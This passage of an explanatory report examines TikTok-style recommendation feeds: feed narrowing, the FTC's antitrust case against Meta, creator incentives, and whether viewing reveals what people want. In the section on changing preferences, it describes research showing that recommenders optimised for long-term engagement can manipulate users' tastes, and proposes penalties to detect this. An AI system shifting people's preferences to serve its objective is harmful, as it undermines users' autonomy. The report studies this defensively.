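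Vombatkere and colleagues, working from the same records, labeled a video as exploitation if they could link it to the person's earlier activity, such as following its creator or recently liking a video with the same hashtag. They labeled all other videos as exploration. By this definition, 30% to 50% of a person's first 1,000 videos were exploitation, and the links came mainly from likes and follows. Scrolling past a video quickly seemed to make less difference.

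The labels can miss real links between videos and include false ones. If Dana likes a chisel video and the next woodworking clip has the same hashtag, the method correctly links the two. It would miss a rust-removal video with no shared hashtag, even if TikTok chose it because of her viewing. A common hashtag such as #funny could link two videos by chance. The researchers therefore compared the records with a randomized set of videos and with the records of five bots that skipped, watched, liked or followed by fixed rules or at random.

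The 30% to 50% is lower than the share of matching videos that most of Baumann and colleagues' bots saw, even though it includes videos linked to any earlier like or follow, while the bots had only one or two interests. The measures are too different to compare directly, but the gap suggests that ordinary feeds are less concentrated than those of bots with so few interests.

The *Washington Post* compared topics using a larger set of donated records. Nearly 900 American users supplied histories covering 14.8 million videos, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* (2025). For each video on a topic, the *Post* counted how many similar videos the person had seen in the previous 50 and how many they saw in the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos people skipped and videos they watched at least 90% of.

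On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health. Watching videos about romantic relationships also made mental-health videos more likely, a link that had also appeared in kentucky_96's feed in 2021.

Comparing the same person before and after removes much of the effect of lasting tastes, so this is stronger evidence than a simple count, but it doesn't remove the effect of a passing mood. Someone having a bad week might finish one video about anxiety, then like or search for others, and the method would attribute the whole increase to the first video. TikTok called the analysis incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the recommender works. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the *Post* on a parallel project, suggested that mental health content may be sticky because people only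 sometimes want to engage with it.

### Whether narrow feeds become extreme or harmful

The evidence that feeds narrow is strong, at least for accounts that respond consistently to a popular subject, but the evidence that they drift to extremes is much weaker. The feed of kentucky_96 moved from general sadness to depression, but the bot's programmers had told it to look for depression and swipe past much of the rest. A bot that selects the darker videos can show that TikTok will respond by recommending more of them. Showing that TikTok itself causes the drift would require an account that responds equally to mild and extreme videos and still receives more of the extreme ones over time.

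The politics accounts in Pecher and colleagues' audit come closest to such a test, but the audit measured which side a video took, not how radical it was. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2024 TikTok audit that found movement towards far-right content, and YouTube studies that found movement towards the mainstream. Guinaudeau (2025) analyzed large random samples of American TikTok videos from October 2024 and October 2025. Political videos made up 1% of posts and 3% of viewing, and moderate content did better than extreme content. These results make a general push towards extremes less likely, though an average across the whole platform could hide a small group of people whose feeds become extreme.

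Harm is harder to study with either method, because bots can't be harmed and viewing records don't include how people felt. Some users describe harm themselves. Kailey Stephen-Lane told the *Post* that she temporarily stopped using TikTok because a stream of videos about obsessive-compulsive disorder was worsening her symptoms. Amy Russell said the app's ADHD videos led her to a diagnosis and treatment that improved her life, but she later couldn't get rid of the videos.

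The quality of the videos matters as well as their number. Anthony Yeung, a psychiatrist at the University of British Columbia, examined 100 top TikTok videos about ADHD and found about half misleading. A feed that repeats such videos could spread false beliefs even if it never becomes more extreme.

Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning some people a less personalized feed. Researchers have done this on Facebook and Instagram by giving consenting users a chronological feed. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), the change substantially altered what people saw but had little effect on their attitudes. Those experiments concerned politics on apps with a social graph, so they can't rule out effects on someone who sees one anxiety video after another on TikTok.

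## What platforms, creators and rivals gain when follows matter less

How hard it is to leave an app depends on what it has that its rivals lack, which on a social-graph app is mostly other people. Suppose Dana and sixty of her friends would all prefer a new app to Facebook. If Dana moves alone, she finds none of them there, so she stays, and each of her friends stays for the same reason. Economists call this a *network effect*, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. It protects Facebook even from a better rival, because the friends would all have to move at about the same time.

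An interest-graph app can entertain Dana even if nobody she knows uses it. It needs a large supply of videos and a model that chooses well among them. The model improves as people use the app, and a better model attracts more use. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call this cycle *data-enabled learning* and distinguish two forms of it. In *across-user learning*, one person's use improves the product for everybody, as when Ana's viewing helped the app choose a video for Sam. In *within-user learning*, a person's use improves the product only for that person. The longer someone stays, the more they lose by leaving, but this involves no network effect because Dana's history improves her own feed whether or not her cousin has the app.

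In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete for the same customers in one period after another. With across-user learning, the value that firm $i$ offers is

$$\text{value}_i = s_i + f_i(\min\{N_i, \bar{N}_i\})$$

Here $s_i$ is the product's value without any learning, $N_i$ is the number of periods in which the firm has won the customers, and $f_i$ converts that experience into extra value. Beyond $\bar{N}_i$ periods, more data add no value.

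Suppose the incumbent's product is worth 10 without data, and data has added 4, the most it can. The entrant's product is worth 12 without data, and data could add up to 3. Customers would get 14 from the incumbent today and 12 from the entrant, but the entrant would eventually offer 15. The entrant can win customers by charging less than cost at first, provided it learns quickly enough for later profits to cover the early losses.

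Free apps can't cut their prices, but they can spend more or accept less revenue. ByteDance advertised TikTok heavily. Meta, which entered short video late, showed relatively few ads in Reels. The US District Court for the District of Columbia cites a TikTok estimate that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022.

A video feed uses both forms of learning, and Hagiu and Wright show that the combination brings back a network effect, even if the product is free. Dana's history will tie her to whichever app she picks, so she has a reason to pick the one she expects others to use, because their data will keep improving it. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright add that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

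### What a long viewing history is worth

The worse Dana's feed would be without her viewing history, the harder it is for her to switch to a rival app. When Douyin's engineers let the ranking model use 100,000 past actions instead of 10,000, people spent only 1.5% more time in the app. Early videos improve a feed far more, since most of the bots in Baumann and colleagues' audit had feeds that shifted towards their interests within 200 videos. If Dana watched about 90 videos a day, which is typical, a rival could learn her main interests in two or three days, or in one long evening if she kept scrolling, though it would need longer to discover a hobby she takes up only in winter.

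A rival can relearn Dana's tastes this quickly only if it already has suitable videos and knows how many other people responded to them. Fast learning therefore helps users move from TikTok to Instagram but helps a start-up much less. Building a competing feed is also expensive. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. Even an improvement too small for Dana to notice can be worth a lot to a platform. Mosseri testified that Instagram operates "in a world where we fight for basis points", which are hundredths of a percent.

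Meta had the money to build a good imitation of TikTok's feed, but TikTok has had less success getting people to use its app to keep up with friends. It had more than 170 million monthly users in the United States at the start of 2025, and it had added contact imports and a tab for videos from friends. Yet a TikTok executive estimated that fewer than 10% of users import their contacts, and people spend only about 1% of their time in the app on the Friends tab.

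Meta also gained a supply of material that doesn't depend on friends posting. On a given day, only about one in 20 active Facebook users shares an original post in the main feed.

### Whether TikTok competes with Facebook

The difference between sharing with friends and watching strangers' videos was central to the antitrust case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued in 2020, alleging that Meta had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. In its post-trial findings, the Federal Trade Commission (2025) defined the market as "personal social networking", built around sharing with friends and family. That market contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. The FTC left out TikTok and YouTube because people use them for entertainment.

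Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. An important part of his reasoning was that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram on friends' content. He described Meta's apps as "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools".

Courts often define a market by asking whether a single owner of certain products could profit by raising their price by about 5%. Since Facebook and Instagram are free, the question here was whether such an owner could profit by making them about 5% worse, for example with more ads, without losing too many people to TikTok. Nobody had measured this directly, so the court relied on evidence of where people spend their time when an app becomes costly or unavailable.

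It considered one experiment the best single piece of evidence. John List, an expert witness for Meta, tracked how 6,000 people used their phones for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two thirds. List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the person's time, so a ratio above 1 means that the app gained more than existing habits would predict:

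| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the FTC placed inside the market, gained less by this measure than TikTok and YouTube, which it left out. Outages and bans produced a similar pattern:

| Event | What people did |
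|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 (90 minutes) | Spent 7% more time on Facebook |
| Indian ban on TikTok, from 2020 | After nine months, spent over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram |
| Outage of Meta's apps, 2021 (several hours) | Turned most to TikTok, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok shutdown in the United States, January 2025 (about half a day) | Spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook, depending on the data |

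The Indian ban is especially useful evidence because it lasted. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries that had matched its usage before the ban. There, time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose by only about 25%, so the ban seems to have roughly doubled Instagram use in India. But Instagram added Reels, a close copy of TikTok, in the same year, so some of the gain probably went to Reels rather than to friends' posts.

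TikTok's American shutdown showed how quickly people can switch apps, but not how quickly a rival can learn a new user's tastes. Most users of each of these apps also use the others, so Instagram already had a profile of many of the people who arrived from TikTok that day.

The FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket that has started selling pet food. It now competes with pet shops, but its customers still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Judge Boasberg replied that people were moving from Meta's apps to TikTok before Reels existed, when those apps still showed mostly friends' posts. When Meta gave Reels to some users and withheld it from others, those who had it spent less time in their Instagram feed.

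Six economists who support the FTC's appeal dispute the inference in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (Salop, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2026). They point out that people may go to an air-conditioned cinema when a storm cuts off their electricity, but that doesn't make cinemas competitors of the power company. They also accuse the court of the *Cellophane fallacy*, named after a 1956 case about the wrapping material. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would drive away too many customers. At that price even poor substitutes look like serious competition, so the test has to start from the price that would exist without the monopoly.

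The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the finding that Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time in the app. Boasberg concluded that ads barely bother people, so the number of ads was unlikely to have distorted the evidence about switching. Salop and colleagues think the figure suggests that Meta had little to gain by showing fewer ads, as they would expect from a monopolist that had already chosen the most profitable number of ads.

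The evidence that these apps compete for time is convincing. It is weaker on whether TikTok can replace a way of keeping up with friends, because all these tests measured use and not what people got from it. If Facebook goes down and Dana watches chisel videos on TikTok, that counts as substitution in the data even though she still hasn't seen her cousin's kitchen. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) similarly objects that the court had no evidence of why people moved. But Meta earns its money from ads shown while people use its apps, so losing that time to TikTok limits how much worse it can make them, regardless of why people switch.

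Market shares depend heavily on which apps count:

| Apps in the market | Meta's share of time |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok and YouTube | about 30% |
| The same apps without YouTube | 54% by the FTC expert's estimate, 42% in third-party data |

Boasberg held that even a 54% market share was too low to establish a monopoly, particularly since Meta's share was falling. The American Antitrust Institute argues that a share above 50% can be enough.

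The FTC announced its appeal on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). One of its arguments, Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, is that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial five years later. This could decide the outcome, because Boasberg acknowledged that personal social networking may still have been a separate market in 2020. The appeals court hadn't yet scheduled oral argument when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August. The FTC was still urging the court to revive the case in October (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

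### Creators without a dependable audience

On an interest-graph app, an unknown creator can reach strangers with a first video, because the app tests new uploads on people who might like them. An established creator loses some of the advantage of a following. Suppose a potter has 10,000 followers on a follow-based app and a fifth of them see each video. Ten videos get 2,000 views each. On an interest-graph app, nine of the ten might get 500 views and the tenth 15,500, for the same total of 20,000. The potter can no longer promise a sponsor 2,000 viewers for each video, or be sure of reaching regular customers before a sale.

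A follow doesn't guarantee many views on TikTok. Users in Zannettou and colleagues' study typically gave followed accounts about 10% of their views, even as the average number of accounts they followed rose from 40 to 350. If that share were divided equally, each account would get about 0.25% of a follower's views at the start and 0.03% at the end. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. People were also watching for longer by the end, but a creator would still need many more followers to get the same number of views from them.

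Attention can be uneven even when entry is easier. A feed could give many newcomers one popular video each and still send most views to a few videos. Zhu and colleagues observed that 5% of users or videos can supply more than 80% of a recommender's training data, which suggests that attention can be very concentrated. But the figure doesn't measure views per creator or compare apps, so it can't show whether a small group of creators gets a larger share of views on TikTok than on an app built on follows.

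Creators also become more dependent on what the platform chooses to reward. Zheng and colleagues found that a feed that rewards watch time favors creators who make longer videos. A platform can also replace individual creators easily. Kuaishou, for example, cut back on content farms without losing watch time. Content farms may be unusually easy to replace, but a popular potter is also easier to replace if viewers never expected to see that particular potter.

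Creators have gained some bargaining power because they can start on another app without first rebuilding a following. Many post the same video to TikTok, Reels and YouTube Shorts, and the platforms compete to attract them. Cross-posting helps rivals build a large library of videos, one of the main things an interest-graph app needs. It also gives viewers less reason to stay with any one app, because many of the same videos are available elsewhere.

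### What a user can take to another app

If Dana leaves a follow-based app, she can write down the 150 accounts she follows and look for them on another app, though the list is useful only if those people and businesses have accounts there. She has no such list of what TikTok has inferred about her.

Copying Sam's embedding into a second app wouldn't help, because the numbers have meaning only relative to the other embeddings in the same model. In the earlier example, Sam's embedding of (0.25, −0.25) matched videos that Ana finished and Ben skipped. The second app might have learned its numbers in a different order or with the signs reversed, so the same embedding could match Sam with dance clips.

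Dana's viewing history would be more useful. Data donation shows that people can obtain such records, and a rival could use them if it recognized the videos. That would be easiest for clips that creators had posted to both apps. For the rest, the rival would need captions or other descriptions to find similar videos. Since an app can learn the main interests from a few hundred views, the history might save Dana only a few days of mediocre recommendations. She might also prefer to leave behind a history that includes videos about her relative's illness.

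Sharing data between companies could help even people who never switch, because a rival that learns from more users becomes a stronger competitor. Hagiu and Wright find that improving the weaker firm's learning generally benefits customers. But if firms know in advance that they will have to share, each new customer's data become less valuable to them. They may then spend less on attracting customers, which can leave customers worse off.

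If Dana left TikTok, she would probably spend more time on Instagram, where she may already have an account. She wouldn't have to persuade anyone to join her, so TikTok has more reason to worry about losing her than an app she uses to keep up with friends would. But TikTok can't tell from a drop in her viewing time what she objected to, because tool videos, ads or a busy week at the hospital could each cause it.

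## Whether watching shows what people want

A rise in Dana's viewing time is as hard to interpret as a drop. If she watches twice as many tool videos this month, the app treats that as evidence that she wants them. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices *revealed preferences*, and those people report *stated preferences*. A For You feed relies mostly on revealed preferences, which can be misleading in several ways.

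The platform may misread Dana, for example by taking her shock at a cut hand for an interest in axes. It may predict her behavior correctly but exploit a weakness of will, by showing her videos she can't resist and later regrets watching. Or a year of tool videos may make her want things she would otherwise never have wanted. These problems call for different remedies, though critics often merge them. A more accurate model would misread Dana less often, but it would also be better at finding videos she can't resist.

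### The case for trusting behavior

People often don't know what they like until they see it. Dana wouldn't have listed rust removal among her interests, so an app that asked for a list would have missed it. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people predicted their reaction to an event more accurately from a stranger's report than from information about the event. A recommender works on the same principle when it uses Ana's viewing to choose videos for Sam.

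People may also give survey answers that flatter themselves. Dana might ask for documentaries because she wants to be someone who watches them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes one way to measure the difference. Young adults scrolled through a mock feed of eight posts and also divided a budget of coins among types of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. This method can't determine which response was closer to what the person really wanted.

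Finally, people would stop using a feed that bored them. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalized one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time there and enjoyed it less. Everyone used the feeds in the same order, so fatigue with the study may have contributed, but the drop in enjoyment suggests that personalization gives people something they like. They also reported more self-regulation in the second week, which is harder to cite in defense of personalization.

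There is some evidence that people can state their tastes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Members later rated 551 of those films. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Members had a smaller advantage at putting two films in the right order. They were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

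But users left 98.8% of the site's 3 million prompts unanswered. Films also come with trailers, directors and reputations, while a stranger's 20-second video gives people much less to base a guess on, and asking about it could take as long as playing it. People may know their tastes quite well but be unable to report them fast enough for a short-video feed.

### When the platform misreads people

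*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

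Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so their revealed preferences favored it. But when asked, participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

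An alternative is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then keeping the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that people were happy to see, but the experiment still suggests that stated preferences have their own bias.

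These results only partly apply to short video. Twitter's algorithm predicted replies and retweets, which anger can provoke, while a video feed depends more on watch time. Politics is a small part of viewing on American TikTok, so a dislike of political recommendations would affect less of the feed. But on short video too, people can spend more time with a feed without rating its contents much higher, and the gap between time spent and ratings can vary by subject. Meta's survey of Reels viewers, which found the company's earlier rules wrong about half the time, is consistent with this.

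Some of this is measurement error, such as the distortion from video length that Chang and colleagues try to remove, but correcting such errors doesn't always lead to a result that people would choose. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a large short-video platform's campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

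Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. It had little evidence of their interest because it rarely showed them any, and the campaign supplied that evidence. In their view, the system corrected a mistake about what people liked, which may be true of their taste in videos. But someone who likes celebrity clips may also want to be asleep at three in the morning, and a record of what they watched doesn't capture that.

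### Giving in to one more video

A model that predicts Dana's tastes perfectly can still keep her watching longer than she wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

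Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. A session goes as follows:

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the session may run too long.
2. While the reflective self is still interested, each video has an average value of $v$. Watching also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
3. After each video, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. It therefore wants $1/(1-q)$ videos on average.
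4. Once it has had enough, further videos have no value to it but still cost $W$. The impulsive self reacts faster, though. With probability $p$, a video is tempting enough that the next one starts before the person considers leaving. This adds $p/(1-p)$ unwanted videos on average.

If the person opens the app, the expected number of videos and the expected welfare, as the reflective self judges it, are

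$$\text{videos} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose that a video is worth 3 to Dana while she is interested, that her time is worth 1 per video, and that $q$ is 0.8, so she wants five videos. The table shows what happens as the feed becomes more tempting:

| Temptation ($p$) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total watched | Welfare |
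|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Dana would watch 24 videos and end up at −9, so she doesn't open the app. In the rows before it, every change that makes her worse off looks like an improvement to an engineer who measures session length.

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the feed had no tempting videos but held Dana's real interest for longer, with $q$ at about 0.89, she would also watch nine videos. Her welfare would then be 18 instead of 6, but the platform would record the same session length.

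In the model, a bad feed can keep its users because people leave only when their welfare falls below zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only temptation, sessions are longest exactly where welfare is zero. Good alternatives make people leave sooner. If Dana's time were worth 2 per video instead of 1, she would stay away once she expected more than 2.5 unwanted videos, compared with ten before. A rival app that is just as hard to put down wouldn't help her much.

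One objection is that the model assumes Dana's reflective self is her real self. After a shift at the hospital, a silly video may be just what she needs, and watching it shouldn't count as a mistake just because her reflective self disapproves. The model can accommodate this because $v$ can include fun and rest. More tempting videos may also be more enjoyable. If $v$ rises with temptation, as $3+p$, Dana's welfare is highest at a temptation of about 0.55. Session length keeps growing until temptation reaches about 0.94, where her welfare is back to zero.

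Another objection is that no platform can observe $p$, $q$ or $v$. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that it can look for signs of them, for example by surveying people after sessions of different lengths to check whether the longer ones left them more satisfied. It could also count visits. If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people open the app, that suggests temptation. They also show that engagement is a good guide when no video is very tempting and all are about equally valuable.

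### How much of the viewing is unwanted

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the size of the problem in *Digital addiction*, using an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones, but not TikTok.

The researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. Another group got an optional tool for setting their own daily limits. 
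In that group, 89% used the tool, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have little reason to do if their use already matched what they wanted.

Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems that habit makes worse. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants weren't representative. The surveys also guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect.

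The apps can still be valuable to their users. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social-media users, but they cite estimates that a single platform is worth at least $50 billion to its users. Paying people to cut back improved their well-being only modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original paper on the experiment, reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. This makes the potato-chip model look too optimistic, because someone who doesn't foresee the unwanted videos will keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

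Short videos may be especially hard to stop watching. Bao (2026), an economist at Princeton, argues that each one requires only a small commitment, so people keep watching one more. Bao studied an American platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes, and inferred how much viewers planned to watch from how much credit they bought (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*, 2026). Paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended. Bao estimates that a temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, so it is still strong when an episode ends and the viewer decides whether to watch another. The 82.1% may not apply to TikTok, because serial dramas have cliffhangers and a For You feed mostly doesn't, but TikTok's videos are also short.

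Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that interruptions help by giving the reflective self a chance to decide. *Can't Stop* (2026), a seven-day field study of 104 people on four short-video platforms, offers some support for this. Among highly impulsive participants, an explicit pop-up worked better than visual or haptic effects that gradually grew stronger.

Experiments that turn off personalization test the recommender's own effect on users. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 participants in the European Union. Turning off personalization reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps. In an earlier four-week experiment on Douyin, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), participants who turned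 off personalization used the app less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who gave up Douyin went back to their old level of use, and their mental health was worse. Personalization therefore seems to contribute to overuse, but the evidence that it harms mental health is weak.

### Staying because everyone else does

People can also use an app with full self-control and still wish it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They used real payments to measure how much students valued four weeks of TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. The last three rows concern a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at a university, but only if two thirds of its students joined.

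| Active users' average valuation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the other participants have been paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The $55 is a revealed preference in the usual sense, and it compares having TikTok with being left out while others have it. By that comparison, it suggests that TikTok benefits its users. But the average user was $24 worse off than on a campus where participants had all left. Together, the two figures imply that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse than nobody having it. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked why people stayed, fear of missing out was the most common reason.

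Students may not have believed that a mass deactivation would happen. In the Instagram survey they put the chance at about 45% on average, but those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less. Some may have disliked technology companies in general, so the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. People valued those apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed clearly positive. A dislike of TikTok could still explain part of the result. The sample is also selective, because only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

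The drop from $55 to $39 shows that even an interest-graph app has some network effect, although TikTok kept most of its value when other students were leaving. Better predictions of Dana's taste would not reveal this problem, because she might enjoy every video, stop when she planned to, and still prefer that her colleagues had something else to talk about at lunch.

### Changing what people want

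A recommender can keep a viewer who likes tool videos watching by finding better ones, or by changing her preferences until she wants nothing else. If its goal is to maximize her total viewing over the next year, both methods serve that goal. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that such a system has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to do so.

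Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, as with embeddings, and the dot product of the two lists is the item's value to the user. A standard engagement measure uses whatever preferences the user has at that moment, so a change in preferences caused by the recommender doesn't count as a loss. They propose training a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift preferences, then comparing the result with two baselines, which they call *safe shifts*: the preferences the user started with and those the user would develop on a feed of random items. They would then penalize the recommender for choosing items that would have little value under either baseline.

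They tested the idea on simulated users, and the table gives the total value of the items chosen under each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

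Carroll and colleagues built a simulation in which recommenders had an incentive to manipulate users. The simulated users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, and some tastes make them more predictable. A recommender that planned ahead scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and lowest when judged by the others. One that considered only the next choice also changed people's preferences, though less, so banning long-term planning wouldn't remove the problem. The results show that the incentive can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so on a real platform, which nobody had measured when the paper was written.

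Preferences also change without manipulation, and a new hobby can be one of the best things an app gives someone. A rule that kept Dana's tastes where they were on her first evening would have prevented her interest in chisels. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't try to freeze preferences. They treat a large departure from both baselines as a reason to investigate, and accept that this will sometimes flag harmless changes.

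The best field evidence comes from politics on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and neither switch affected party identification.

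The algorithm had led some people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This could explain why the experiments that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed found little change in attitudes. It also makes the follow list a less independent record of what people want, since an algorithm may have influenced whom they follow.

The evidence on short video is stronger for changes in people's desire to use an app than for changes in their tastes. Participants used Douyin less after a period without personalization, but that doesn't show whether their taste in videos changed. *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, a set of registered experiments at two Chinese universities, looks beyond app use. It has students turn off short-video recommendations, then measures how they weigh the present against the future.

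Platforms could also run the random-feed comparison that Carroll and colleagues need. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which 2 million users got randomly selected posts instead of their personalized feeds. That experiment was about toxic content, but the same design could track whether tastes in music, hobbies or anything else develop differently under a random feed.

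### When a choice is the viewer's own

Whether this influence wrongs Dana depends on what makes a choice her own, or *autonomous*, and philosophers disagree about that. On one view, often associated with Harry Frankfurt, a desire is someone's own if they endorse it on reflection. On this view, if Dana is glad the next morning that she spent an hour on chisels, the choice was hers, however easily the app predicted it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people set limits on their own use, which suggests that much of it would fail this test.

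However, the feed may also have shaped Dana's reflection. After a year of tool videos, she might approve of watching them because she has watched so many. A defender of the endorsement view can require that she still approve after learning where the desire came from. She might learn that the app began showing her tool videos because she once let a frying-pan video play twice, and still be glad of her interest in them.

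Other philosophers focus on how the influence works. They think a feed that exploits Dana's tiredness at one in the morning undermines her autonomy even if she later approves. A platform could object that a ranking model has no intentions and tells no lies, but people choose what the model optimizes, and simulations by Carroll and colleagues show how that choice can reward manipulation nobody intended. Defining where manipulation begins is harder, because every way of ordering a feed has some influence. One attempt at a measurable boundary is to compare the feed with a random one.

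Joseph Raz defended a third approach, in which autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. Dana seems to have plenty, since she can close TikTok, open another app or read a book. The students Bursztyn and colleagues studied had those options too, but most TikTok users among them preferred that everyone leave together, which none of them could choose alone. Adding options can also backfire. When Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to users who pick from several suggested videos, each extra suggestion makes it more likely that one will tempt the impulsive self. Raz's view can allow for this because it requires worthwhile options, not simply more of them.

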